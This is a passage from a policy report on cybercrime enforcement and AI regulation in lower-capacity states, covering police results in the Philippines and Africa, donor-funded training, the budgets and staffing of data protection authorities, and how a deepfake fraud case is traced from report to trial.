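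These courses have often not become a regular part of a judge's education. At a GLACY+ workshop in November 2023, about 32 delegates from 20 African countries agreed that they needed national strategies for training judges and prosecutors in cybercrime and electronic evidence, according to the Council of Europe's *GLACY+: Selected African countries attend the Regional Workshop on Judicial Training Strategies*. Without a strategy, training for each new intake of judges depends on whether a donor offers another workshop. The Philippines sends cybercrime cases to designated courts, so fewer judges need the training and each gets more practice.

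### Keeping staff and paying the bills

Training makes an investigator more attractive to other employers, and even donors struggle to compete for staff. An independent evaluation for the Council of Europe (2023) found two recent cases in which project offices paid substantially less than other organisations in the same country for equivalent jobs. The offices had trouble recruiting, and the remaining staff took on the extra work. Police forces on civil-service pay scales are unlikely to find it easier to compete.

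Some training programs make cybercrime expertise less dependent on individuals, so that people who leave are easier to replace. British-funded courses for South African police recruits included sessions for future trainers, and a regional cybersecurity school in Dakar now teaches cybercrime investigation through a set curriculum.

Running costs often become a problem after a laboratory opens. Phone-extraction software typically needs a paid licence every year and updates for new phone models, so a donor-equipped laboratory can be out of date within a couple of years. The tools provided at INTERPOL's mobile forensics workshop in Harare in December 2025 will also need continued funding.

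Governments also tend to fund equipment before staff. The Philippine technology department's 2026 budget plan added one billion pesos (about US$17 million) for cybersecurity. Of this, 812 million was for an operations centre and about 63 million, or 6 per cent, for personnel, according to Manila Bulletin's *Cybercrime surge justifies additional P1B for DICT security budget* (2025).

The Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC), which coordinates the Philippine agencies, wanted nearly 900 million pesos for 2026 but received 480 million in the proposed budget (Rosales, 2025, *Cybercrime agency seeks P900-M budget for 2026*). In its budget papers, the Department of Budget and Management set the center a target of 5,000 cases "handled, monitored, and assisted", up from a baseline of 90. An agency can meet such a target most easily by logging more calls.

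### What the Philippine police have achieved

Police in the Philippines do complete cybercrime cases. In *Cyber cops on patrol* (Villanueva, 2025), the Anti-Cybercrime Group's director, Bernard Yang, reports 608 arrests between December 2024 and June 2025, and at least 116 convictions.

Of the convictions, 42 came under a 2024 law against financial account scams and 33 under a 2022 law on registering SIM cards. These laws punish acts such as lending a bank account to scammers or registering a SIM card with false details. Police can prove these offences without finding whoever designed the scam or showing whether AI wrote the messages. As with Vietnam's closed list of high-risk systems, the way the laws were drafted made them much easier to enforce. Another 21 convictions came under laws on chainsaws and fireworks, which people had apparently been selling illegally online. Those convictions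 show little about the group's technical ability.

Its methods are mostly traditional too. In the first quarter of 2026 the group arrested 332 people, according to GMA News' *PNP-ACG* (2026). It caught 205 of them through entrapment, in which officers typically pose as buyers or victims, and another 119 were already wanted. Only eight were arrested during searches for computer data. An AI regulator could copy the undercover method fairly cheaply, for instance by having its staff apply for loans, but the arrests do not show that the group could analyze how a credit model works.

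Philippine arrest figures are hard to compare. Yang also said that police had arrested 5,099 people for online offences between January and mid-June 2025, according to GMA News' *Over 5,000 arrested for cybercrimes in 1st half of 2025, says PNP* (2025). That is more than eight times the figure he gave for a slightly longer period. The group's later rate of about 110 arrests a month fits the lower figure, so the higher one probably includes arrests by other police units or uses a broader definition of online offences.

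Even the direction of the trend is uncertain. According to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT*, officials reported that recorded incidents fell by 38 per cent, from 14,529 in 2024 to 8,987 in 2025. But the 2025 data ended in October, and the same rate over a full year would give about 10,800 incidents. That would be a slight rise if the 2024 total was 10,004, as the Manila Bulletin article reports.

Conviction counts are more informative when compared with the number of cases of the same type. The justice department reported 523 convictions from 750 cases of online sexual abuse of children since 2009, according to Manila Bulletin's *DOJ notes rise in convictions on child abuse exploitation cases* (2024). Rappler obtained the department's figures on cyber libel (online defamation) up to May 2022 through a freedom of information request.

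| Type of case | Period | Cases | Convictions | Convictions per 100 cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online sexual abuse of children | 2009 to April 2024 | 750 | 523 | 70 | Manila Bulletin |
| All cybercrime | November 2024 to October 2025 | 2,933 | 252 | 9 | Newsbytes.PH |
| Cyber libel | 2012 to May 2022 | about 3,770 | 12 | 0.3 | Rappler |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The figure for all cybercrime compares one year's new court cases with convictions in cases that mostly began earlier, and the libel total includes complaints still with prosecutors. But differences in counting are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 70 and 9. In child abuse cases the images are evidence of a crime, and foreign police and charities have spent years sending tips and supporting the prosecutions. The country does much better with the same courts when the evidence is clear and outside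 help is steady. Even so, officials called the number of convictions unsatisfactory and wanted prosecutors to file more cases.

### Arrests across Africa

INTERPOL runs its African cybercrime campaigns through the African Joint Operation against Cybercrime (AFJOC), which the UK funds. The campaigns have grown quickly. An operation in 2023 led to 14 arrests, according to teiss' *Interpol cybercrime crackdown in Africa leads to 1200 arrests*. The first Operation Serengeti, in autumn 2024, led to 1,006 arrests in 19 countries, according to INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024).

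In Serengeti 2.0, which followed between June and August 2025, police in 18 African countries worked with British investigators to arrest 1,209 people and recover US$97.4 million, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). In Zambia they arrested 15 people over an investment fraud that had taken an estimated US$300 million from 65,000 victims. In Angola they closed 25 cryptocurrency mines and confiscated equipment worth more than US$37 million, which the government plans to use to supply power to poorer areas.

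Red Card 2.0, an operation against online scams in Africa, ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and led to 651 arrests, according to INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026). Police recovered US$4.3 million, a little under a tenth of the US$45 million in losses they linked to the scams.

These operations suggest that lower-capacity states can enforce at least some technical rules. Police forces that report having almost no adequate equipment still found suspects, searched buildings and froze money, though they had a lot of help. New Lines Magazine's *Inside Operation Serengeti 2.0 and Africa's War on Cybercrime* describes how TRM Labs, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, linked a ransomware gang to Ghana, where police then arrested 68 people. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Local officers had the legal power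 to make the arrests, but much of the technical detection came from abroad.

An arrest is also an early step in a case. INTERPOL's announcements of Serengeti 2.0 and Red Card 2.0 list no convictions, which is understandable so soon after the raids. But its 2026 assessment, published ten months after Serengeti 2.0 ended, still describes that operation by its arrests, servers and seized devices. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that no full list of cases from the first Serengeti was available, so outsiders would find it difficult to follow the suspects through the courts. As a very rough guide, Serengeti 2.0 would eventually produce about 230 convictions at the Philippine group's ratio of 116 convictions to 608 arrests. Many of the African units have fewer people and worse laboratories, so the real number could be much lower.

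The arrest counts are also unreliable. The 2026 assessment gives 120 arrests for Serengeti 2.0, while the original announcement gave 1,209. INTERPOL (2026) seems to have repeated the error when it later credited four operations, including Serengeti 2.0 and Red Card 2.0, with "more than 1,500 arrests". The separate figures for the four operations add up to 1,605 if Serengeti 2.0 led to 120 arrests, and 2,694 if it led to 1,209.

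INTERPOL advises national units to track how many cases they resolve and how much of their evidence courts admit. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a UN research institute's review, similarly warns against relying on seizures alone. The operations show that police forces can find and detain suspects, but until the forces publish court results, it is unclear whether they can prove their cases.

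### Costa Rica and Brazil

Costa Rica had taken most of the recommended steps before its 2022 ransomware crisis. It had joined the Budapest Convention in 2017 and taken part in GLACY+. In April 2022 the ransomware group Conti attacked the finance ministry and other public bodies, and in May the new president declared a national emergency. At the end of May another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals.

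A better cybercrime unit could have done little about the attackers, because Conti's leaders worked largely from Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. The most visible response came from the United States, which offered up to US$10 million for information on the leaders and in 2023 promised Costa Rica US$25 million, mainly to defend its networks. Network defense was probably a sensible priority, since backups and monitoring also protect against future attackers. But an emergency may therefore bring in a lot of money without adding many detectives or prosecutors.

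Brazil's Federal Police are a much larger force and have had suspects they could arrest. In January 2024 they carried out five arrest warrants against people they suspected of running Grandoreiro, malicious software that steals from bank accounts in Latin America and Spain. ESET, a Slovak security company, supplied technical analysis of the network. Other researchers found new versions of Grandoreiro in use later that year, so the police had not arrested everyone who could maintain the code. Still, they had used a company's technical findings to obtain warrants from a judge, and an AI regulator would need to use outside testers' findings in much the same way.

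### What donors paid for

The Council of Europe's evaluation is the fullest account of what donor money bought. It covers nine cybercrime projects active between 2018 and 2021, with a combined budget of €50.6 million. One of them, GLACY+, worked in 17 countries, including the Philippines, Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica. The evaluators credited the projects with 30 changes in legislation, four in policy and one in practice.

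The evaluators still called the work highly successful, largely because more countries had joined the Budapest Convention and brought their laws into line with it. The number of changed practices was low partly because six of the nine projects were still running, and because the evaluators separately counted 13 cases in which institutions had become stronger. But the same evaluation found 13 changes in working practices from projects against human trafficking, which cost about a ninth as much. A changed practice could be anything from a new form to a new way of running investigations, so the two totals don't measure the size of the effects, but they do suggest that the cybercrime projects were much better at changing laws than at changing what officers do.

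The evaluators also compared 41 countries to see what makes a legislature act. Council of Europe assessments and technical help mattered but were not enough alone. The most important other factors were media coverage and the inclusion of cybercrime in the government's own policies. If that holds for AI laws too, donors will have trouble creating an agency that the government does not want.

British reviewers were more cautious about AFJOC and the related training. The UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* covers £4.5 million of spending in one year. All 11 outputs, mostly courses and workshops, scored 4, and the programme delivered almost everything it had promised, but progress towards the wider outcomes was rated only amber. The programme could more easily show that it had trained judges than that trials had improved. The reviewers asked for clear indicators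 and monitoring until at least March 2026.

The sums are also small for the number of countries involved. AFJOC's budget for 2024 and 2025 was £2.68 million, according to INTERPOL's *AFJOC*. That is about £27,000 a year for each of the 49 countries, which can pay for workshops and joint operations but hardly for a laboratory. Donors can also cut funding for reasons unrelated to the countries they support. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK cut a separate global cyber programme from a planned £13.8 million to £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (22/23)*. A unit that relies on such money for its software licences could lose them after a similar cut.

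Laws have probably lasted best after the projects ended, because a statute needs no renewal. There is some sign that skills have lasted too. GLACY-e, the successor to GLACY+, began in December 2023 and supports 26 countries, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *GLACY-e*. Eight countries that received earlier help, including the Philippines, Ghana and Senegal, now share their experience with neighbours. The donors chose those countries, so the arrangement doesn't prove that their units are good, but it would make little sense if nothing had survived. Equipment looks less durable. AFJOC began in 2021, and four years later 94 per cent of the agencies in INTERPOL's survey still lacked sufficient forensic tools. The shortage might have been worse without AFJOC, but no one has compared similar countries with and without the help.

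### Powers that reach critics

Building this capacity also gives the state new ways to watch and punish people. New Lines Magazine reports that Zambia closed the scam centre in Lusaka using its 2025 Cyber Security Act, which the president had abruptly signed months earlier. According to the magazine, the law also criminalises "false information" that causes "public ridicule" or damages a reputation, and it lets the authorities intercept communications in real time with few procedural checks. The US embassy warned Americans in Zambia about an "intrusive surveillance ecosystem". INTERPOL's assessment lists new Zambian cybercrime legislation as progress and does not mention these objections.

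Equipment raises the same problem. Police can use an IMSI catcher, which imitates a mobile phone mast and identifies the phones in range, to find a kidnapper or to list everyone at a demonstration. INTERPOL includes IMSI catchers in the equipment that African units lack and recommends that national budgets provide for them.

In the Philippines, online libel tops the official list of recorded cybercrimes, ahead of hacking and fraud. By May 2022, according to Rappler, those cases had led to 12 convictions, four acquittals and 1,131 dismissals, with more than 2,500 still before courts or prosecutors. Rappler has a direct stake in the subject, since a court convicted its co-founder, Maria Ressa, of cyber libel in 2020, but its numbers come from the justice department.

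Even when a libel case is dismissed, the accused has had to pay a lawyer and worry for months, which may be all that a powerful complainant wants. Libel complaints also take up time that prosecutors could spend on fraud cases. A unit that has to show results will be tempted to pursue libel, because the author's name is usually on the post and the investigation needs little forensic work. Bangladesh's ban on AI-made misinformation would create the same temptation.

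Donors have been slow to treat this as their problem. The British reviewers recommended adding human rights to the risks that the Africa programme monitors. They also concluded that its human rights assessments must be in place before any project starts. Narrower offences would help, as would warrants from judges willing to refuse them. But judges can question an application to search a phone or intercept messages only if they understand what the police are asking for, so training them matters as much for restraining a cybercrime unit as for winning its cases.

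## Building and funding a regulator

A cybercrime unit needs a suspected crime before it can act. The lender in Manila could turn away thousands of people because of a faulty scoring model without committing a crime, so some civilian agency has to supervise it. A legislature can create a new agency or give the work to an existing regulator. It then has to decide who pays for the agency and what kind of staff it should have.

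### A new agency or an existing one

A new AI agency puts a country's few specialists in one place. Four people who can test a model will probably achieve more together than in four separate ministries, and they may notice when a bank and a hospital are using the same faulty software. But a new agency has no case files or reputation, and the government has to appoint a head, find an office and set a pay scale before the agency can examine any systems.

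A data protection authority already has these things. It can usually demand records and take complaints, and AI systems that make decisions about individuals nearly always process personal data. Nigeria's data protection act, for example, entitles people to human review of automated decisions that may significantly affect them. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the lack of such review among the commission's main areas of investigation and enforcement, and calls the problem "quite notorious" in credit scoring. The commission can therefore take up a case very similar to the Manila one without an AI law. It has much less authority over AI that does harm without using personal data, such as software that keeps aircraft apart. A consumer protection authority can cover some of that gap, because it can act against an unsafe or falsely advertised product whether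 or not it contains AI.

Existing sector regulators could enforce AI rules, since they know their industries best. A central bank's examiners already visit lenders, and lenders fear losing their licences more than they fear most fines. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein argues for this approach in small states. Deasey-Weinstein leads the AI work on the digital strategy of the Cayman Islands, which have 89,000 people and no dedicated AI regulator. The islands' government is looking to equip its financial regulator and its ombudsman to handle AI instead of creating a new body. This is still a plan, and because the Cayman Islands are rich, their capacity is limited by size and not by poverty. The approach also leaves gaps, since recruiters and landlords often have no sector regulator. Each regulator would also need its own engineers.

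Most lower-capacity states would probably do best to let existing regulators keep the cases in their own fields and to set up a small technical unit inside one of them to help the rest. A separate agency makes more sense once that unit has more work than its host can manage.

### Three working authorities

Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria have built data protection authorities in the past decade, and their records give some idea of what an AI regulator could expect. The Kenyan figures below come from the data protection commissioner's annual report, which Kenya's parliament received with the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. The budget of South Africa's Information Regulator comes from its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026), the breach reports from its *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025), and the staff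 number from the law firm Michalsons.

| Authority | Staff | Money | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Roughly 100 (inferred from the audit) | Budget of 860 million shillings (US$6.7 million), 2024/25 | 2,071 complaints and 46 audits or inspections, 2024/25 |
| South Africa, Information Regulator | About 100 (2025) | Budget of 140 million rand (about US$8 million), 2026/27 | 1,727 reports of data breaches, 2024/25 |
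| Nigeria, Data Protection Commission | No figure | Compliance revenue of 4.99 billion naira (about US$3.3 million), 2025 | 146 investigations and 38,661 registered organisations, 2025 |

These institutions are operating and handling cases. Kenya's office opened in November 2020 and had seven regional offices by mid-2025. It resolved 1,988 of the year's complaints but issued only 101 formal determinations, so most complaints must have ended less formally. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the office had received 9,061 complaints by January 2026 and ordered compensation 184 times, in about 2 per cent of cases.

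Kenya's penalty figures are unreliable. One part of the annual report gives 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices for the year, while another gives 16 and 20. The auditor-general examined the accounts but gave no assurance about these counts.

South Africa's regulator enforces two laws, one on personal data and one on access to information. Its 2026/27 budget gives the data protection programme 22.4 million rand, of which 21.4 million is pay. That leaves 946,000 rand (about US$55,000) for everything else the programme buys that year, though a separate administration budget covers lawyers and computers. The regulator expected breach reports to rise by 45 per cent, to 2,500, in 2025/26, but its total budget is growing by only 3.4 per cent in 2026/27. It has no call centre and no automated case management system. It has also lowered some of its targets. It finished 99 per cent of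 complex complaints about access to information in 2024/25, but aims to finish only half on time in 2026/27.

### Budgets, fees and fines

Money from the national budget doesn't depend on how many companies register or how many the regulator punishes, but it can arrive late, and a government can cut it. Kenya's treasury provided 94 per cent of the data protection office's budget in 2024/25, and the commissioner complained that late payments had delayed the office's work. The office's plans also exceed its funding. Its strategy for 2025 to 2029 would cost 12.6 billion shillings, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. That averages about 2.5 billion shillings a year, nearly three times the 2024/25 budget.

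A regulator can raise money by charging fees to the companies it regulates. Nigeria has taken this further than Kenya by licensing private firms (306 in 2025) to help organisations comply and file yearly audit returns with the commission. The commission's compliance revenue rose from 94 million naira in 2022 to 4.99 billion in 2025. That growth is large even allowing for high inflation, though the figures do not separate fees from penalties.

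This model suits a state with few inspectors, but it has weaknesses. Organisations choose and pay the firms that check them, so a strict auditor may lose clients. The commission received only 3,327 returns in the latest cycle, down from 4,691 in the one before. The latest figure is about 9 per cent of registered organisations, although some of these may not have to file. Kenya tried something similar and missed its target for private-sector audits because some companies could not afford the accredited auditors.

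A regulator funded by fees may also come to prioritise registrations over investigations. Nigeria's commission opened 213 investigations in 2024 and 146 in 2025, while its revenue more than tripled. The drop in investigations might have another cause, since the commission gave organisations six months of 2025 to prepare for a new directive. But a finance ministry that judges the commission by its revenue would have no reason to worry about that drop.

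Fines are the worst source of regular income because they are unpredictable. In August 2026 Brazil's data protection authority fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, 153.7 million reais, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026). That is several times the yearly budget of the Kenyan office. A regulator that kept such a sum would have plenty of money for a few years and then need another large case. Companies would also argue, with some justification, that it had a financial interest in finding them guilty. It is safer to send fines to the treasury and fund the regulator from the budget, with modest fees for the companies whose systems take the most work to supervise.

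### Specialists and seconded officials

A new regulator can get seconded officials quickly, and they are already on the government payroll. They know how to get documents from ministries, and an experienced lawyer or inspector can learn the relevant parts of an AI law in a few weeks. Bangladesh's data governance authority would probably start with seconded officials. They might therefore do well at handling registration and complaints and at spotting missing impact assessments, but they would struggle to check a company's claim that its model is accurate.

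Specialists who can answer such claims are hard to keep. The chair of South Africa's regulator, Pansy Tlakula, has described it as a "training ground" whose staff leave for better pay in the private sector. *InfoReg accelerates digital projects despite budget constraints* (Malinga, 2025) reported that the regulator planned to expand its staff in 2025 despite its financial constraints. Its pay budget rose by 29 per cent in 2025/26, but its latest plan still lists poor retention and low morale among its weaknesses. Kenya's office also names staff retention as a major risk because industry wants data protection experts.

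However, an agency probably needs only a few people with rare skills. It could borrow most of its lawyers and investigators from elsewhere in government and pay market rates to three or four engineers. The main obstacle may be civil-service rules that forbid paying an engineer more than the director.

### What a unit of 15 would cost

Kenya's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of a small AI unit inside an existing authority. The data protection office spent 204.8 million shillings on employees in 2024/25, including pensions. The auditor-general found that two employees with disabilities made up about 2 per cent of the staff, implying a workforce of about 100. The average employee cost about 2.05 million shillings a year, or US$16,000 at 129 shillings to the dollar.

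The unit in this example has a head, four technical specialists, and ten lawyers, investigators and support staff. The pay multiples and dollar amounts are assumptions, while the average pay and the rent come from the accounts.

| Item | Assumption | Million shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lawyers, investigators and support staff | The office's average cost | 20.5 |
| Head of unit | Twice the average | 4.1 |
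| Four technical specialists | Three times the average | 24.6 |
| Rent | The office's present rent per person | 7.6 |
| Computing, software and access to models | US$100,000 | 12.9 |
| Training and travel | US$3,000 per person | 5.8 |
| Two audits by outside experts | US$50,000 each | 12.9 |
| Court costs | US$75,000 | 9.7 |
| Contingency | 10 per cent of the above | 9.8 |
| **Total** | | **107.9** |

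The total is about US$840,000 a year, or an eighth of the office's budget. The headcount is the least certain input, because "about 2 per cent" could mean 80 to 130 people. That range would put the total between 93 million and 124 million shillings. The estimate also leaves out the cost of setting up the unit, and one hard-fought case against a large company could cost several times the court budget.

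Paying the four specialists more than the office average adds only 18 million shillings to the cost, including contingency, and without the higher pay the unit would probably have no one who could test a model. Registration fees alone could not fund the unit, because the 50 million shillings the office collected from them in 2024/25 would cover less than half the cost. But a government that can afford a data protection authority can probably afford this unit too.

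### AI offices that did not open

If a small unit is affordable, lack of money cannot fully explain why some promised AI bodies have not opened. Chowdhury and Das reported on three of them at the end of April 2026, and their status may have changed since.

Ghana's 2023 strategy promised a Responsible AI Office, but the office did not exist two months after the cabinet approved the strategy. That delay has more to do with slow approval than with a failure to set up the office. Rwanda's delay is harder to excuse, because it approved its policy in April 2023 and its own Responsible AI Office had still not opened three years later. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an ethics council, which had not been set up either. Meanwhile, Indonesia's police began using facial recognition without a legal framework, which an ethics council might have questioned.

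Rwanda's large funding gap is weak evidence about whether it could afford an AI office, because the US$76.5 million estimate covers the whole AI policy. The US$1.2 million that Rwanda had raised as of 2023 would pay for the unit in the Kenyan example for about 17 months. Rwanda may have needed the money for other parts of the policy, or been unwilling to open an office without lasting funds. Still, a government that waits for the full budget may long delay a regulator that it could have started small.

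These three countries are also a biased sample, because Chowdhury and Das chose them to illustrate a gap. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, by contrast, show that governments with limited means can open a regulator and keep it running. One difference is that a statute requires each of those regulators to exist, whereas the missing AI bodies were only promised in strategies and policies. This affects funding, because a commissioner required by law can ask parliament for money and an office without staff has no one to do so.

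A government can pass a law that requires a regulator and then fail to create one. Indonesia's 2022 personal data protection law requires an agency, but the government had not set it up when the two-year transition period ended in October 2024. It is unclear whether the agency has opened since.

### The European Union's delays

The European Union has had many of the same problems despite having far more money. Its AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, has around 140 staff, according to Chowdhury and Das. That is not many more than the Kenyan or South African authority has, although national authorities in member states are supposed to handle most high-risk systems.

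Many of those states were late. According to Deasey-Weinstein, eight had named a single point of contact by the August 2025 deadline. That is a narrower step than designating an enforcement body, so a few other states may have chosen a body without completing the formalities.

Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* describes two failures besides those of national governments. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and in February 2026 the European Commission missed its deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. In May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk duties from that August to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

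Other parts of the law took effect on schedule. The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, as did transparency rules, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan. Four months is too short to judge how well the office uses its powers.

Preparing to enforce a broad AI law takes much longer than writing it, even for the European Union, which is rich and has enforced data protection law since 2018. The EU's delays weaken the argument that a lower-capacity state should copy the whole AI Act, because such a state would need the same missing standards and guidance and would have little influence over when they appeared.

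But poorer states are still at a disadvantage. European governments already have product safety inspectors, courts used to technical disputes, and a large pool of engineers. If they postpone a duty by 16 months, they have a good chance of being ready when it takes effect. A state with none of these may gain little from a postponement unless it spends the time hiring people.

### Judging the government that appointed the regulator

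Governments are among the heaviest users of AI systems that affect people's rights, such as facial recognition and software that checks welfare claims. An AI regulator therefore has to judge the same government that appoints its head and pays its staff.

The method of appointment gives some protection. Kenya's president appoints the data commissioner for a single six-year term, after a competition run by the Public Service Commission. A commissioner who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the president, although they may still want another public job afterwards. The first commissioner took office in November 2020, so her term should have ended in November 2026. In South Africa, a parliamentary committee interviewed seven candidates for two posts on the Information Regulator in June 2026 and agreed unanimously on its choices (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). This process at least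 lets members of several parties question a candidate who looks too close to a minister.

Control of money and administration may matter more. The Kenyan office receives its treasury funds through the government department for ICT and the digital economy, which may well run or promote systems that the commissioner has to judge. South Africa's regulator began as a branch of the justice department. It formally became a separate public entity in March 2024, but two years later it still relied on the department's systems and was reporting delays in buying what it needed. The regulator warns in its latest plan that this could compromise its independence. Nigeria's arrangements also look mixed. The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) has a section on the commission's independence, but the minister for the digital economy wrote the foreword to the commission's latest annual report and promised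 continued "strategic support".

How these authorities treat public bodies is better evidence than their legal status. Kenya's office planned 30 audits or inspections of public bodies in 2024/25 and carried out 31, about two-thirds of the year's total. In 2025, Nigeria's President Bola Tinubu ordered every ministry and agency to comply with the data protection act. Yet public bodies accounted for only 42 of the 2,224 audits the commission sorted by sector, compared with 897 in finance. Nigeria has a large public sector, so many ministries probably did not file.

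South Africa's regulator has gone furthest in acting against its own government. It ordered the education department to stop publishing school-leaving exam results in newspapers, saying this breached pupils' privacy. The department appealed, and in December 2025 the High Court set aside the regulator's notices, ruling that publishing the results in that form did not involve identifiable personal information. The court refused leave to appeal in June 2026, but the regulator is still pursuing the case, according to Michalsons.

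The regulator may well have been wrong about the law. Still, it acted against one ministry while depending on another for basic services, which suggests that a regulator can act independently before it is fully separate from the government. Independence can also be expensive. The court ordered the regulator to pay legal costs, and the regulator has warned in its own plan that it may not have enough money to defend its decisions. A government could therefore weaken a regulator it dislikes, without dismissing anyone, if it can keep appealing until the regulator's legal budget runs out.

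A state could reduce this pressure by giving some of the work on public systems to its national auditor. Kenya's auditor-general reported that the country's data protection office had broken the law by employing too few people with disabilities and by having no climate change unit. Checking for such breaches is much like checking whether a ministry has listed its AI systems and assessed their risks. The auditor already visits public bodies, so it could make these checks itself and pass harder questions, such as whether a welfare model wrongly rejects people, to the technical unit.

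## Finding violations and obtaining evidence

A regulator has to learn that something is wrong before its lawyers or engineers can help. A woman rejected by the lender in Manila cannot see that people with the same income in another district got loans. By contrast, someone who loses savings to a fake investment advert finds out, usually when they try to withdraw their money and can't. An agency that only waits for complaints will therefore hear about the fraud but not about the credit score's unequal treatment of applicants.

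### How an agency learns of a breach

| Method | Cost to the agency | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Staff to sort and answer them | Harm that victims notice, such as lost money | Harm that victims cannot see or are ashamed to report |
| Mandatory incident reports | Low, since companies write them, but someone has to read them | Failures that a company notices and admits | Faults that nobody noticed, and harm from systems working as designed |
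| Registers of systems | Building the list and keeping it current | Who runs which system | Unregistered systems, and how registered ones behave |
| Journalists and civil groups | Little, apart from collecting the evidence again | Misuse that companies or ministries hide | Small, dull or rural cases |
| The agency's own searches | The highest, in staff time and legal powers | Patterns that no individual could see | Whatever nobody thought to look for |

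Complaints are a sensible place to start, but people stop complaining if nothing happens. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports that nearly half of reported scam incidents in Southeast Asia go unresolved (*Nearly Half of Reported Scam Incidents Go Unresolved Across Southeast Asia*, 2026). A victim may call a case unresolved because the money never came back, so the figure does not measure how often police investigated.

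Complaints also provide little information about AI, because, as Lucente notes, police and victim records have no structured way to record its use. Striking individual cases therefore shape policy. The survey figures are shaky too. INTERPOL reports that 55 per cent of African cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI, with 47 per cent "occasionally" and 8 per cent "frequently". Those look like answers to a question about how often police see AI. If so, 55 per cent is the share of countries that see it at least occasionally, and the share of cases could be far lower. Adding a question about fake voices and videos to the complaint form would cost almost nothing and give a better estimate.

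Incident reports suit sudden failures, such as a surgical robot that injures a patient. A lender with a biased scoring model may see no incident to report, because the model behaves the same way every day. With a register, the agency at least knows whom to ask. Officials can check the register against government contracts and the customer lists that software suppliers publish to attract business.

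Journalists and civil groups are most useful for exposing the state's own misuse of AI, which it seldom reports. An agency usually cannot rely on a newspaper article in court, so it has to obtain the underlying documents or find the witnesses. Laws against "false information", like Zambia's, can scare away the people who would have supplied this evidence.

The agency will probably find the unfair score only by searching for it itself. Suppose again that the lender approves 60 per cent of applicants from one district and 42 per cent from another. A standard statistical test on a random sample of about 120 decisions from each district would detect a gap of that size roughly four times in five. An officer with a spreadsheet and 240 records could therefore detect a gap that no single applicant could see. The agency would need the power to demand those records, and the lender would need to be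 under a duty to keep them.

Searching for fraud can be cheap too. Meta publishes a searchable library of the adverts running on its services, and an official could search it every morning for the names of ministers and well-known businesspeople.

### A deepfake fraud from report to trial

INTERPOL reports that a deepfake video of a prominent public figure promoted a fraudulent investment scheme in Uganda, and that victims lost more than US$2 million before the authorities intervened. It does not mention a trial. In a fictional case of the same type, a shopkeeper in Kampala sees such a video in an advert on a social platform, chats with a "broker" on a messaging app, and sends US$2,000 by mobile money.

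The table's figures for delays by banks and telecom operators come from INTERPOL's African assessment. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found in 2014 that formal requests for evidence held abroad normally took 6 to 24 months.

| Stage | Who holds the evidence | What police need | Time | Where the case can collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The victim | Her consent | A day, if she reports at once | She is ashamed, or has deleted the chat |
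| Money | Bank or mobile-money operator | Usually a court order | Weeks to months | The money has moved on |
| Phone number | Telecom operator | Usually a court order | Weeks | The SIM card is in a false name |
| Advert and chat | Social platform abroad | A request to preserve data, then a direct or formal request | 6 to 24 months for a formal request | The platform has deleted the records |
| Video | AI company, if there is one | The same as for the platform | The same, once police know which company | The fraudster ran the model on a private computer |
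| Trial | Police and company witnesses | A judge's acceptance of the evidence | No figure available | Nobody can explain where a file came from |

The first mistake could happen at the police station, if an officer only photographs the advert. The photograph records the account's display name, which the fraudster can change in seconds. The platform needs the account's web address or number to find the account.

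Stopping the money is the most urgent problem. A mobile-money transfer takes seconds, but banks that spot a suspicious transaction often cannot freeze the account without a court order. In the Philippines, a 2024 law on financial account scams lets institutions hold disputed funds for up to 30 days without one. A similar power in Kampala would probably save more victims' money than a better laboratory.

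When the order arrives, it may lead to a money mule, someone who receives stolen funds and passes them on. Many mules answered fake job adverts for "financial agents". In a survey that INTERPOL cites, almost 77 per cent of Africans who had encountered fraud knew of money muling, but only 12 per cent understood its legal consequences. A mule can therefore plausibly claim to have thought the job was honest. Offences that punish lending an account, like those behind many of the Philippine convictions, make this defence harder to use.

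The telecom operator's records show the name used to register the SIM card and whether someone recently moved the number to a new card. But fraudsters use AI to combine real and invented personal details into identities that pass registration checks, so the name may not identify the culprit. The best remaining evidence may be the platform's records, such as the internet addresses used to log in and the payment card used to buy the advert.

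INTERPOL reports that African police lack clear, lawful channels for requesting data from Meta and TikTok. Both companies run online portals for police requests, so part of the problem may be that national law does not provide for their use or that officers do not know about them.

The order of the requests also matters. Suppose the platform deletes login records after 90 days, the bank order takes eight weeks and the telecom order takes five. (These figures are invented.) An officer who finishes each step before starting the next will reach the platform on day 91, after the records are deleted. The officer could avoid this by spending an hour on the first day asking the platform to preserve them.

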